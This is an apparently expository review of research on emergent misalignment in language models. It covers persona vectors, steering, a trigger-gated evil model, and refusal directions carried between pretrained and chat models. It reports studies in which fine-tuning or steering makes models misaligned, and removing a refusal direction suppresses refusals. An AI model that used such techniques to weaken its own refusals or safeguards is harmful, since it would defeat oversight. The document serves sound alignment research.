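Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. To test this, they chose 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activation in the *original* model and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were.

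After fine-tuning, the models gave less evil answers to prompts further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The distance therefore predicts, before anyone fine-tunes the model, which prompts will get more evil answers afterwards.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method predicts single answers. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. Open-endedness is also a confound in the advice datasets, because open-ended prompts lie closer to them and give a model more room to answer badly. It can't be the whole explanation, since distance was still related to evil answers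 for insecure code, where it was not strongly linked to open-endedness.

A constant shift can be consistent with the distance account because the same vector can affect prompts differently, as with the backdoor in the risk task. Alternatively, fine-tuning may shift activations more on prompts that resemble its data, in which case one fixed vector would be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

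Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that fine-tuning produces a shared shift in activations, with some variation between prompts. Fine-tuning moved the activations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. Adding the average shift from the training prompts to the original model's activations brought test prompts closer to their fine-tuned state midway through the model, though not always at the end. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts in the original model also tended to shift in more similar ways. These measurements only compare activations, so they don't show how much of the misaligned behaviour the average shift would produce.

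Li and colleagues also use distance to argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with original models prompted to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. The second average is misleading because it combines −0.66 for Olmo with +0.69 for Gemma. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The argument works for the other models, but it doesn't rule out a persona that some prompts bring out more than others.

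One experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested how misalignment spreads in a much simpler setting, an artificial world with five subject domains and six tasks. A model trained to misbehave on one task in one domain also misbehaved on that task in the other four domains, but the other tasks stayed largely intact. If language models generalise in a similar way, the format of the training examples could matter more than their subject, as Li and colleagues found.

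### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Training led to this narrow solution when the loss included a penalty for changing the model's predictions (a KL divergence penalty), and to broad misalignment when it didn't. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining.

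Minder and colleagues' overfitting explanation suggests why. A constant update is enough to make a model misbehave everywhere, but misbehaving only on medical questions also requires a gate that limits the update to those questions. When all the training data is medical, adding the gate never lowers the loss. The penalty helps because it makes the gate lower the loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a narrower solution without such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several schedules and looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another while staying better aligned on other subjects. On their larger question sets, the biggest alignment advantage was about 4 points out of 100, and runs that fitted the data better were generally more misaligned. This is weak evidence that narrow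 solutions are rare, because the schedules change how training proceeds but don't reward restricting the behaviour to finance. It does indicate that a developer is unlikely to find a narrow solution by adjusting the learning rate.

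## Persona directions that exist before fine-tuning

Broad misalignment would also be easy to learn if the model already had most of what it needs. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by and about many kinds of people, including liars and villains, so it may well have a direction for malice before anyone fine-tunes it on bad advice. Fine-tuning could then make the model misbehave everywhere just by moving its activations along that direction. In that case, fine-tuning has *recruited* the direction. If moving activations along the direction didn't cause misbehavior in the original model, fine-tuning has *installed* it.

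If fine-tuning recruits a direction that already exists, that direction should also work in the original model, because the later layers already respond to it. A direction installed by fine-tuning should do little there, because its effect depends on the weights that fine-tuning changed.

### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or hallucination (presenting made-up content as fact). Unlike a difference vector, it comes from a single model. Experimenters instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, and a judge model discards answers that don't comply. They then average the activations over the tokens of each set and subtract:

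v_trait = mean of h over answers with the trait − mean of h over answers without it

One question for the trait "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer would be to keep the money and return the empty wallet.

Projecting a difference vector v onto v_trait measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along the trait:

shift = (v · v_trait) / (length of v_trait)

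The shift is 6/2 = 3 for the difference vector (1, 3, 0) from the earlier example and an invented persona vector (0, 2, 0).

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model shows the trait, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five degrees of wrongness. On neutral questions, the models moved furthest along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Both the shift and misalignment increased with the wrongness of the training data. Among the models trained on maths, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

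Persona vectors are less useful for predicting misalignment before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had proposed running the training data through the original model and flagging any dataset with a large projection onto the vector for a bad trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this by teaching the same 12 false facts with two datasets. One came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but both had similar projections on every trait. The vectors detected that the data was false but couldn't be used to predict how much misalignment it would cause.

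Even after training, a shift along a persona vector can be partly a generic effect of fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 fine-tunes of one pretrained model, each for a different trait. All 276 pairs of difference vectors had positive cosine similarity, including pairs for opposite traits. A drift shared by all 24 fine-tunes made up about 52% of each vector's length, which alone would give two otherwise unrelated fine-tunes a similarity of 0.52², or 0.27. A harmless fine-tune in the same format is therefore an essential control. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues included one, trained on correct answers.

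The shift can also depend on a trigger. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to act evil only after a trigger. The model's activations moved along the evil vector when the trigger was present and stayed near their original level otherwise.

### Adding the vector during training

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes preventive steering, which adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. This is meant to stop the model from learning a bad trait from its training data. Because the vector already supplies the trait, changing the weights to produce it lowers the training loss by less.

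As a simplification, suppose the model fits the training data best when its activations shift by an amount a along the persona vector. If the experimenter adds c along that vector during training, the weight changes only need to produce a shift of a − c, which remains when the experimenter stops adding c. If c = a, the trait doesn't change. If the data is harmless, a is 0, so adding a positive c leaves the model with less of the trait than it started with. Steering away from the trait makes c negative, so the model ends up with more of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would have given it.

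There is evidence for all of these predictions. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventive steering brought hallucination back to its original level and kept accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning also returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37%. When the training data was harmless, preventive steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels, almost to zero.

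Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with random vectors of matched size did not raise the rate.

These results don't identify the direction that ordinary fine-tuning uses, because anything that produces the trait during training reduces the pressure to learn it, even if fine-tuning would otherwise have produced it along a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning doesn't always move a model towards the misaligned persona. Training a LoRA on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B towards it and gave 3.4% misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%, and it moved the chat version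 of the model away from the persona.

Preventive steering also worked less well in an independent test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three chat models trained on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, trait scores after training were 89% to 100%. With the strongest steering, hallucination stayed at 70% or more in every model, and sycophancy ranged from 28% to 76%. Tang and Murillo's team steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

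The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on how often models carried out harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to control. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 91.2% to 6.3%. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the steering mostly prevented this. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop was large in all three models.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

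Most persona vectors come from chat models, so they could be products of chat training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. A pretrained model doesn't follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue a description of a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind. They did the same for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

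The first usable vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness appeared after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. Adding the evil vector to that same checkpoint raised its evil score by 9.7 points out of 100. At the checkpoints tested with controls, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random vectors or vectors computed from shuffled labels. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently in character. The humour vector developed later and stayed weak.

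The researchers then added the vectors from pretraining to the finished chat model. The table shows how many points each vector added to the score for its trait.

| Where the vector came from | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | no vector |
| 210 billion tokens | 5.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2.97 trillion tokens | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
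| End of pretraining (6.08 trillion) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Finished chat model | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona directions form early and still steer the model after chat training. The table supports a weaker claim. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect on the chat model, but only of a tenth of a point. The model evidently had a direction for evil at that checkpoint, but the direction changed later in pretraining. The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. Vectors from the end of pretraining have 58% of the effect of the chat model's own vector for evil and 13% for humour.

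The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, also varied by trait. Vectors from the end of its pretraining raised the chat model's scores by 29.8 points for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness, but by only 4.5 for evil.

There is also more than one direction for evil. The researchers extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and their pairwise similarities were all below 0.5. Each vector still raised the evil score on the other two kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was small enough that it could be due to chance. If several dissimilar vectors can make a model act evil, a fine-tuned model may be using mechanisms that the original model already had, even when its difference vector looks unlike the persona vector extracted earlier.

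These experiments show that, after pretraining, models already have directions that later fine-tuning could use. None of the experiments included harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning does use these directions.

### A subspace found before any harmful fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests that link. Its author, the independent researcher Nadaf, had the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker.

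Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, including code and sport. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four main directions of the differences, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

Nadaf compared pairs of these subspaces using a score that is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random four-dimensional subspaces would score 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average. The subspaces for the four domains scored 0.513, 657 times as much.

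The ratio of 657 is less impressive than it sounds because the chance level is tiny in such a large space. Subspaces found by contrasting formal with casual writing scored 0.801 across domains, over 1,000 times chance. Comparing the persona subspaces with those for style and topic is more informative. The part common to the persona subspaces scored only 0.182 against the part common to the style subspaces, and 0.097 against the equivalent for topics. The model seems to represent reckless speakers mostly separately from style or subject.

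Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and then intervened on it in three ways.

| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Same intervention with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.7% to 27.5% |
| Remove it only when the fine-tuned model runs | 36% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Add it to the model that was never fine-tuned | 0.0% to 45.4% | stays at zero |

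The last row is the sufficiency test. The rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the strength of the addition, and at least 98% of the answers were coherent. The subspace was found without using a misaligned model, so the chat model must already have contained whatever produced the misalignment. The test also used the open questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, so a loss of refusals is a less likely explanation than it was for Cao and colleagues' results. But as in their results, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. Nadaf limited the strength to keep the answers coherent, not to match the size of the shift that fine-tuning makes. The result shows that steering can misalign the chat model, but not that fine-tuning misaligns it in the same way.

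Removing the subspace during training is more relevant to the route, but that experiment has a serious confound. The fine-tuned model normally gave the kind of bad advice it was trained on about 90% of the time, and this fell to zero with the subspace removed. A model that never learned the bad advice has nothing to generalise from, so the experiment can't show whether the subspace spreads misbehaviour to new topics or is needed to learn it at all. Nadaf acknowledges this and adds that the measures of learning and generalisation come from the same alignment score, so they would tend to fall together anyway. Nadaf also didn't test whether the resulting model could still portray a bad character.

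The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but it may have carried much less of the model's activity, so removing it perhaps disturbed the model less. A better control would also match the amount of activity. The persona subspace partly overlaps a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing it might simply have disrupted that character. Nadaf ruled this out by leaving the assistant direction intact, and the rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%.

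Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. Either the model has other ways to produce them, or removing the subspace after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention.

### What training does to the weights

Nadaf then tried blocking the weight updates along the subspace instead of removing it from the activations. This had no effect on misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%), and the model learned the bad advice nearly as well as usual. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result makes sense if fine-tuning reaches the subspace indirectly. An update in an early layer can add a vector b entirely outside the persona subspace, and the unchanged later layers can turn b into a shift J(h)b inside the subspace.

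This may also explain why editing the weights after training failed. Nadaf tried three edits:

- Subtracting the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment.
- Clearing the subspace from matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what came out lay inside the cleared subspace. Adding the directions to the edited model also caused misalignment at the same strength as before, though this is less surprising, because a vector added from outside bypasses the edited matrices.
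- Separating the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad author, and removing only the disposition. The ability declined more than the disposition did, but the test was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

All three edits translated directions in activation space into weights in the same way, and the result overlapped the weight directions behind misalignment only about as much as chance would predict. These results are good evidence against that translation method, but only weak evidence that no edit could work. Restricting training in the weight directions that misaligned models share instead reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and weakened the model's ability to portray a bad author by about 60%.

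Nadaf also tested whether training heads towards misalignment from the first step, by measuring how much the first weight update raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones on unrelated prompts. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code raised it more than the same code presented as teaching material did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and an update on ordinary chat favoured misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did. After training, the models trained on the teaching version were, if anything, more misaligned, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code. The first-update measure also doesn't involve the persona subspace, so it provides little evidence about recruitment.

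Two further results concern why broad misalignment is easy to learn. Nadaf found that, in weight space, the pretrained model's loss curves about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones. This is evidence against one possible reason, that training moves easily along the persona directions because the loss is flat there. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four domains also didn't weaken its effect. The model trained on the mixture gave 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for models each trained on a single domain, although a gap of this size could be chance.

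All of these results come from one author and one 14-billion-parameter model, and the harmful fine-tuning used LoRA. The direction existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been through chat training when Nadaf extracted the subspace. Chat training may have created the direction or sharpened something from pretraining. The results of Moskvoretskii and colleagues make it more plausible that the direction originated in pretraining, but they studied different models and extracted their vectors differently. Nadaf thinks the most valuable next measurement would be to repeat the extraction on the pretrained model.

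### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) claims more generally that ordinary chat training mostly changes when a model's existing features are active and adds few new ones. A feature here is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The researchers trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six pretrained models and applied them to the chat versions.

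The old dictionaries still worked fairly well. The share of variation they failed to explain rose by 7 to 8 percentage points in total, mostly because of the switch to chat text rather than to the chat model. This could be because chat training had barely changed the activations, so the researchers looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. Even there, the dictionary's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the models, so it captured part of what was new. But of all the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

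The researchers ran a causal test on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They built an approximate refusal direction from the pretrained model's features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing this direction from the chat model suppressed most refusals, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests about half the time. A direction built from the features that responded most in the pretrained model worked much less well. Only 5 of the 64 features in the two sets were the same. Chat training had apparently connected harmful requests to features that previously served some other purpose. The researchers intervened only on the chat model, so the test doesn't show that these features could cause refusals before chat training.

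*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation more active, and features related to safety and the assistant's identity less active. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

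This kind of evidence is biased towards finding recruitment. A dictionary trained only on the pretrained model has no entries for new directions, so a new direction ends up either in the reconstruction error or as an odd combination of old features. Training one dictionary on both models doesn't fully fix this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that such dictionaries use their limited number of active features on what the models share and can miss what is specific to the fine-tune. Even a small reconstruction error could contain a direction that fine-tuning added and that has a large effect on behaviour.

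### How to tell installed from recruited

Activation space contains every direction before fine-tuning, but the original model may not use a given persona direction. The two explanations predict different results on four tests.

| Test | If fine-tuning recruited the direction | If fine-tuning installed it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a direction for the trait in the original model | There is one, and it affects behaviour | There is none |
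| Add the fine-tuned model's shift to the original at its natural size | The behaviour appears | Little happens |
| Measure how much of the shift lies along the earlier direction | Far more than after a harmless fine-tune | About as much |
| Remove the earlier direction during training | The behaviour doesn't form, but other learning continues | The behaviour forms anyway |

Some of these tests can wrongly suggest that fine-tuning installed the direction. A safety-trained model may refuse to write the examples needed to extract a direction, even if it has that direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports this problem in one model. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still evoked the trait in the original, though there was no random-vector control. Training can also bypass the usual direction. According to Nadaf, when Chen, Arditi and colleagues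 penalised movement along a persona vector during training, the model learned the trait along other directions.

Fine-tuning can also create one part of a behaviour and reuse another. In the rank-one update b(a·x) from earlier, it could learn a new detector a while reusing an existing direction b. This is probably what happened in the model that became evil only after a trigger. For backtracking, fine-tuning seems instead to have added the mechanism that acts on an existing direction.

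*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning both moves the assistant towards a darker character and makes the model worse at keeping different characters distinct. Using a persona vector to steer the original model until it is as misaligned as the fine-tuned one could help separate these effects. If fine-tuning only selects an existing persona, both models should lose about the same amount of their ability to play other characters. If the fine-tuned model loses much more, the vector reproduces the misalignment but not all the effects of the training.

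## Carrying chat training, preference training and refusal back to the pretrained model

In most of the tests described so far, the original model was already a chat model and the fine-tuning was narrow. Chat training uses much more varied data, so the model is less likely to learn one constant shift, and Minder and colleagues found little trace of one with their method. A vector from a chat model might therefore have less effect in the pretrained model than a vector from a narrowly fine-tuned model has in the original chat model.

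Few researchers have tested this with a difference vector. Most take a vector from the chat model alone, by contrasting its activations on two sets of prompts, and add it to the pretrained model. If that works, it shows that both models respond to the vector in a similar way, but not that chat training consisted of adding it.

### Following instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors for individual instructions. For example, they ran an instruction-tuned model on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without an instruction to answer in JSON format. The average difference in activations at the last token is the vector for JSON. When steering for a format, they raised the activation's component along the vector only to its average value on prompts that contain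 the instruction.

They first steered the instruction-tuned models themselves. When the prompts didn't mention the format, four such models produced it about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% with it. They then added vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the pretrained versions. Both pretrained models produced the right format more often, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A vector for brevity from the tuned 9B model also shortened the pretrained model's answers, and increasing its strength shortened them further.

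For the 2B model, vectors from the tuned version worked better in the pretrained version than the pretrained version's own vectors. This is probably because a pretrained model often doesn't follow instructions, so adding one to the prompt changes its activations less in the ways that matter for following it.

These vectors seem to specify what to produce more than they make the model generally willing to obey. When the researchers decoded some of them into words, the JSON vector gave "json" and an opening brace, and the Urdu vector gave "Islam" and "Pakistan". The vector for an instruction *not* to use a certain word made that word more likely, so they had to subtract the vector for including it instead. Steering also did poorly on an instruction to end with a particular sentence, because the sentence differed between prompts and the averaged vector couldn't contain all of them. A pretrained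 model has already seen plenty of JSON and Urdu, so the vector only has to make them more likely.

A 2026 forum post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, comes closer to chat training as a whole. It kept the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base fixed and trained steering vectors to make the model better at predicting example conversations. The smallest version had one vector for each of the 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in total compared with the model's 4 billion weights. The best results came from three vectors per layer. The steered model answered questions and consistently called itself an AI assistant. On 25 short tasks graded by Claude Haiku 4.5, its scores approached those of the official instruction-tuned version. Its main weakness was ending its turns. One of the better versions typically managed six to eight exchanges before it began writing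 the user's messages too.

The author trained these vectors on the pretrained model without using anything from the chat model. The experiment shows that a few fixed vectors can make this pretrained model act as an assistant, but not that chat training does it the same way. The post gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the vectors were far shorter than the differences between the pretrained and tuned models' activations. A few unusually large activations might account for part of the gap. The model also kept producing conversations when the author reversed the vectors, although it ended its turns much less often. Much of the conversational behaviour evidently came from the pretrained model and the format of the prompt.

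### The claim that DPO adds one vector

Developers often follow instruction training with preference training, and a common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a worse answer y_l. The model minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) − Δ_ref])

where π is the probability the model gives an answer, Δ_ref is the same gap in log-probability before training, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer by more than it did originally.

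Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, claim that the effect of DPO on a model's activations is roughly

h_DPO(x) ≈ h_original(x) + αv

with the same v for every prompt. They conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe.

Their argument starts at the model's last layer. The model scores each possible next token y by the dot product h·e_y, where e_y is a fixed output vector for that token. The log-probability is this score minus a term that is the same for every token:

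log π(y | x) = h·e_y − log Σ exp(h·e_y′)

The shared term cancels when two tokens are compared after the same prompt, which leaves

log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = h·(e_w − e_l)

The quickest way to lower the loss by moving h is therefore to move it along v = e_w − e_l.

This is correct for a single token, but the claim is much broader. *MetaSteer* (2026) restates the result more narrowly, for one next-token comparison between a fixed pair of tokens. A different pair gives a different v. If one training example favours "Sorry" over "Sure" and another favours "Paris" over "Rome", the derivation doesn't imply that their vectors agree. Real answers also have many tokens. After the first token where two answers differ, their contexts differ, so h differs too and the shared terms no longer cancel.

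Moreover, training changes the weights and moves h only as a consequence, so h needn't move along v. The same argument would also make pretraining equally shallow, because in ordinary next-token training, as in DPO, the gradient with respect to h is a combination of output vectors.

### What the DPO experiments found

The claim could be true even if the derivation doesn't prove it. Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, with DPO on two public preference datasets and compared its final-layer activations before and after training.

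- The change on each prompt pointed almost the same way as the average change, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.
- One direction dominated the changes. The second-largest singular value, which measures the strength of the next most important direction, was typically less than a tenth of the largest.
- Adding v to the pretrained model's activations improved ratings of its answers and made them less toxic, up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, the answers drifted away from the request.
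- Subtracting an averaged vector from the DPO model brought its behaviour almost back to that of the pretrained model.

The high similarities are less informative than they look. Gröger and colleagues found that, inside the network, even LoRAs with random weights shift activations in similar directions on different inputs.

The subtraction result is not independent evidence either. If the change at the final layer is nearly the same on every prompt, subtracting the average change must nearly restore that layer's original activations, whatever training did to the earlier layers.

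The addition does test sufficiency, but Raina and colleagues added the difference between output vectors, whereas they measured similarity with the average change in activations. They treat these two vectors as the same without reporting how similar the two are. They also report no comparison with random vectors of equal length or with another kind of fine-tuning. Because they applied DPO directly to a pretrained model, some of the improvement may come simply from learning to answer like a chat assistant.

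Using the final layer limits what these results can show. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a constant vector added there changes each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Suppose the pretrained model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure" is −1 on a harmful request and −4 on a harmless one. A vector that adds 2.5 to this difference changes it to 1.5 and −1.5, so the model now tends to refuse only the harmful request. This works because the pretrained model already scored the two requests differently. No constant vector at this layer could make the model refuse the harmless request but not the harmful one.

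Vectors added at earlier layers can do more, because the later layers process them together with the prompt. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared vectors trained at different layers of a mathematics model. The last-layer vector changed the final activations in a quite different direction from the others, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21. Final-layer results for DPO are therefore a poor guide to what a vector would do in the middle of the network.

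### Whether DPO leaves beliefs alone

These experiments don't establish the claim "behave, not believe", even if it is accurate. They only measure what the model writes, such as its helpfulness or toxicity, and don't separate a change in belief from a change in behaviour. A vector can also carry something very like a belief, such as which real city "City 12345" stands for.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with two models trained from it. One had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example conversations, and the other was Meta's finished Instruct model. In each model they found a truthfulness direction by contrasting activations on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in.

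The three directions were very similar. Adding or subtracting the pretrained model's direction changed the tuned models' true-or-false judgements about as effectively as their own directions did. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the effects differed by at most 0.04. Causal tracing, a form of patching that locates where a model uses a fact, also gave nearly the same locations before and after tuning.

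So chat training seems to leave the representation of truth largely intact, at least for simple facts. But this only partly supports Raina and colleagues, because a model could keep the same direction for truth while changing which statements it represents as true. The study also didn't examine moral values or isolate the effect of DPO.

Du and colleagues also found that patching activations for a fact from the pretrained model into a tuned one almost always transferred the fact, but patching from the tuned model into the pretrained one often failed. Chat training had apparently created some new representations of facts that the pretrained model's later layers couldn't use. If copying the activations themselves fails, a constant vector is unlikely to work either.

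### Preferences patched into the pretrained model

Patching from the tuned model into the pretrained one worked better in a small study of preferences. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used 80 pairs of preferred and worse answers to measure how much more probable the preferred answer was under the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. Chaudhury then replaced the model's activations, one layer at a time, with those of the instruction-tuned version. Replacing them in the middle layers increased the preferred answers' advantage. Patching in random noise or the pretrained model's own activations had almost no effect.

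Keeping only the four main directions of the tuned activations preserved the whole effect (161.6 compared with 160.3, in log-probability). Chaudhury concludes that alignment through preference training is directional and low-rank. The result doesn't show that a fixed vector would work, because the patch still sets the amount of each direction separately for every input.

Activations from preferred answers raised the preference and activations from worse answers lowered it, but this could also happen simply because activations carry information about the text they came from. The regression meant to confirm which layer matters doesn't do so, because its only non-zero coefficient is negative. Taken literally, this means larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. The tuned model was Meta's released chat model, so the study can't separate the effects of preference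 training from those of the rest of chat training.

### Refusal before chat training

Refusal is the best-studied part of chat training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. This direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's activations.

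In an appendix, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" looks for each chat model's refusal direction in the activations of its pretrained parent. The direction is expressed similarly in the chat models and the four pretrained models shown, so it isn't new in the chat models. But the appendix only measures similarity, and a pretrained model could use the direction to represent that a request is harmful without refusing because of it.

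Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran the steering test in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024). They first gave pretrained models 100 harmful requests in a chat-like format and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. Three pretrained models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

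Adding the chat models' refusal directions to pretrained Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B made them refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction from the same pretrained models almost eliminated their own refusals, so they were already using it before chat training, which had recruited the direction in the previous section's sense.

The results for the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, were less clear. Adding the chat model's direction still caused refusals, but removing it didn't prevent them. LLaMA 1 7B's own direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.

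LLaMA 1's developers collected its web data before ChatGPT's release. By the time the other two models were trained, ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web, and the models may have learned to refuse from them. Commenters on the post add that Qwen2's developers reported including instruction data in pretraining, so Qwen 1.5 may have seen some too. If so, part of what looks like a product of pretraining is really a product of early chat training, and the same doubt applies to the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. Such data can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests.

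The prompt probably contributes too, because it labels the speaker an assistant, and a model trained to predict text may predict that an assistant would refuse. One of the researchers reported in the comments that Pythia 12B, another pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that refusal also depends on persona directions after chat training.

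### Refusal directions in pretrained, SFT and Instruct models

Du and colleagues tested transfer the other way, from the pretrained model to models trained from it. They added each refusal direction on 100 harmless requests to see whether it caused refusals, and removed it on 100 harmful ones to see whether refusals depended on it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused, before and after adding | Harmful requests refused, before and after removing |
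|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 1%, 59% | 21%, 17% |
| SFT | SFT | 1%, 100% | 99%, 79% |
| SFT | Pretrained | 1%, 85% | 99%, 99% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0%, 100% | 98%, 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 0%, 98% | 98%, 36% |
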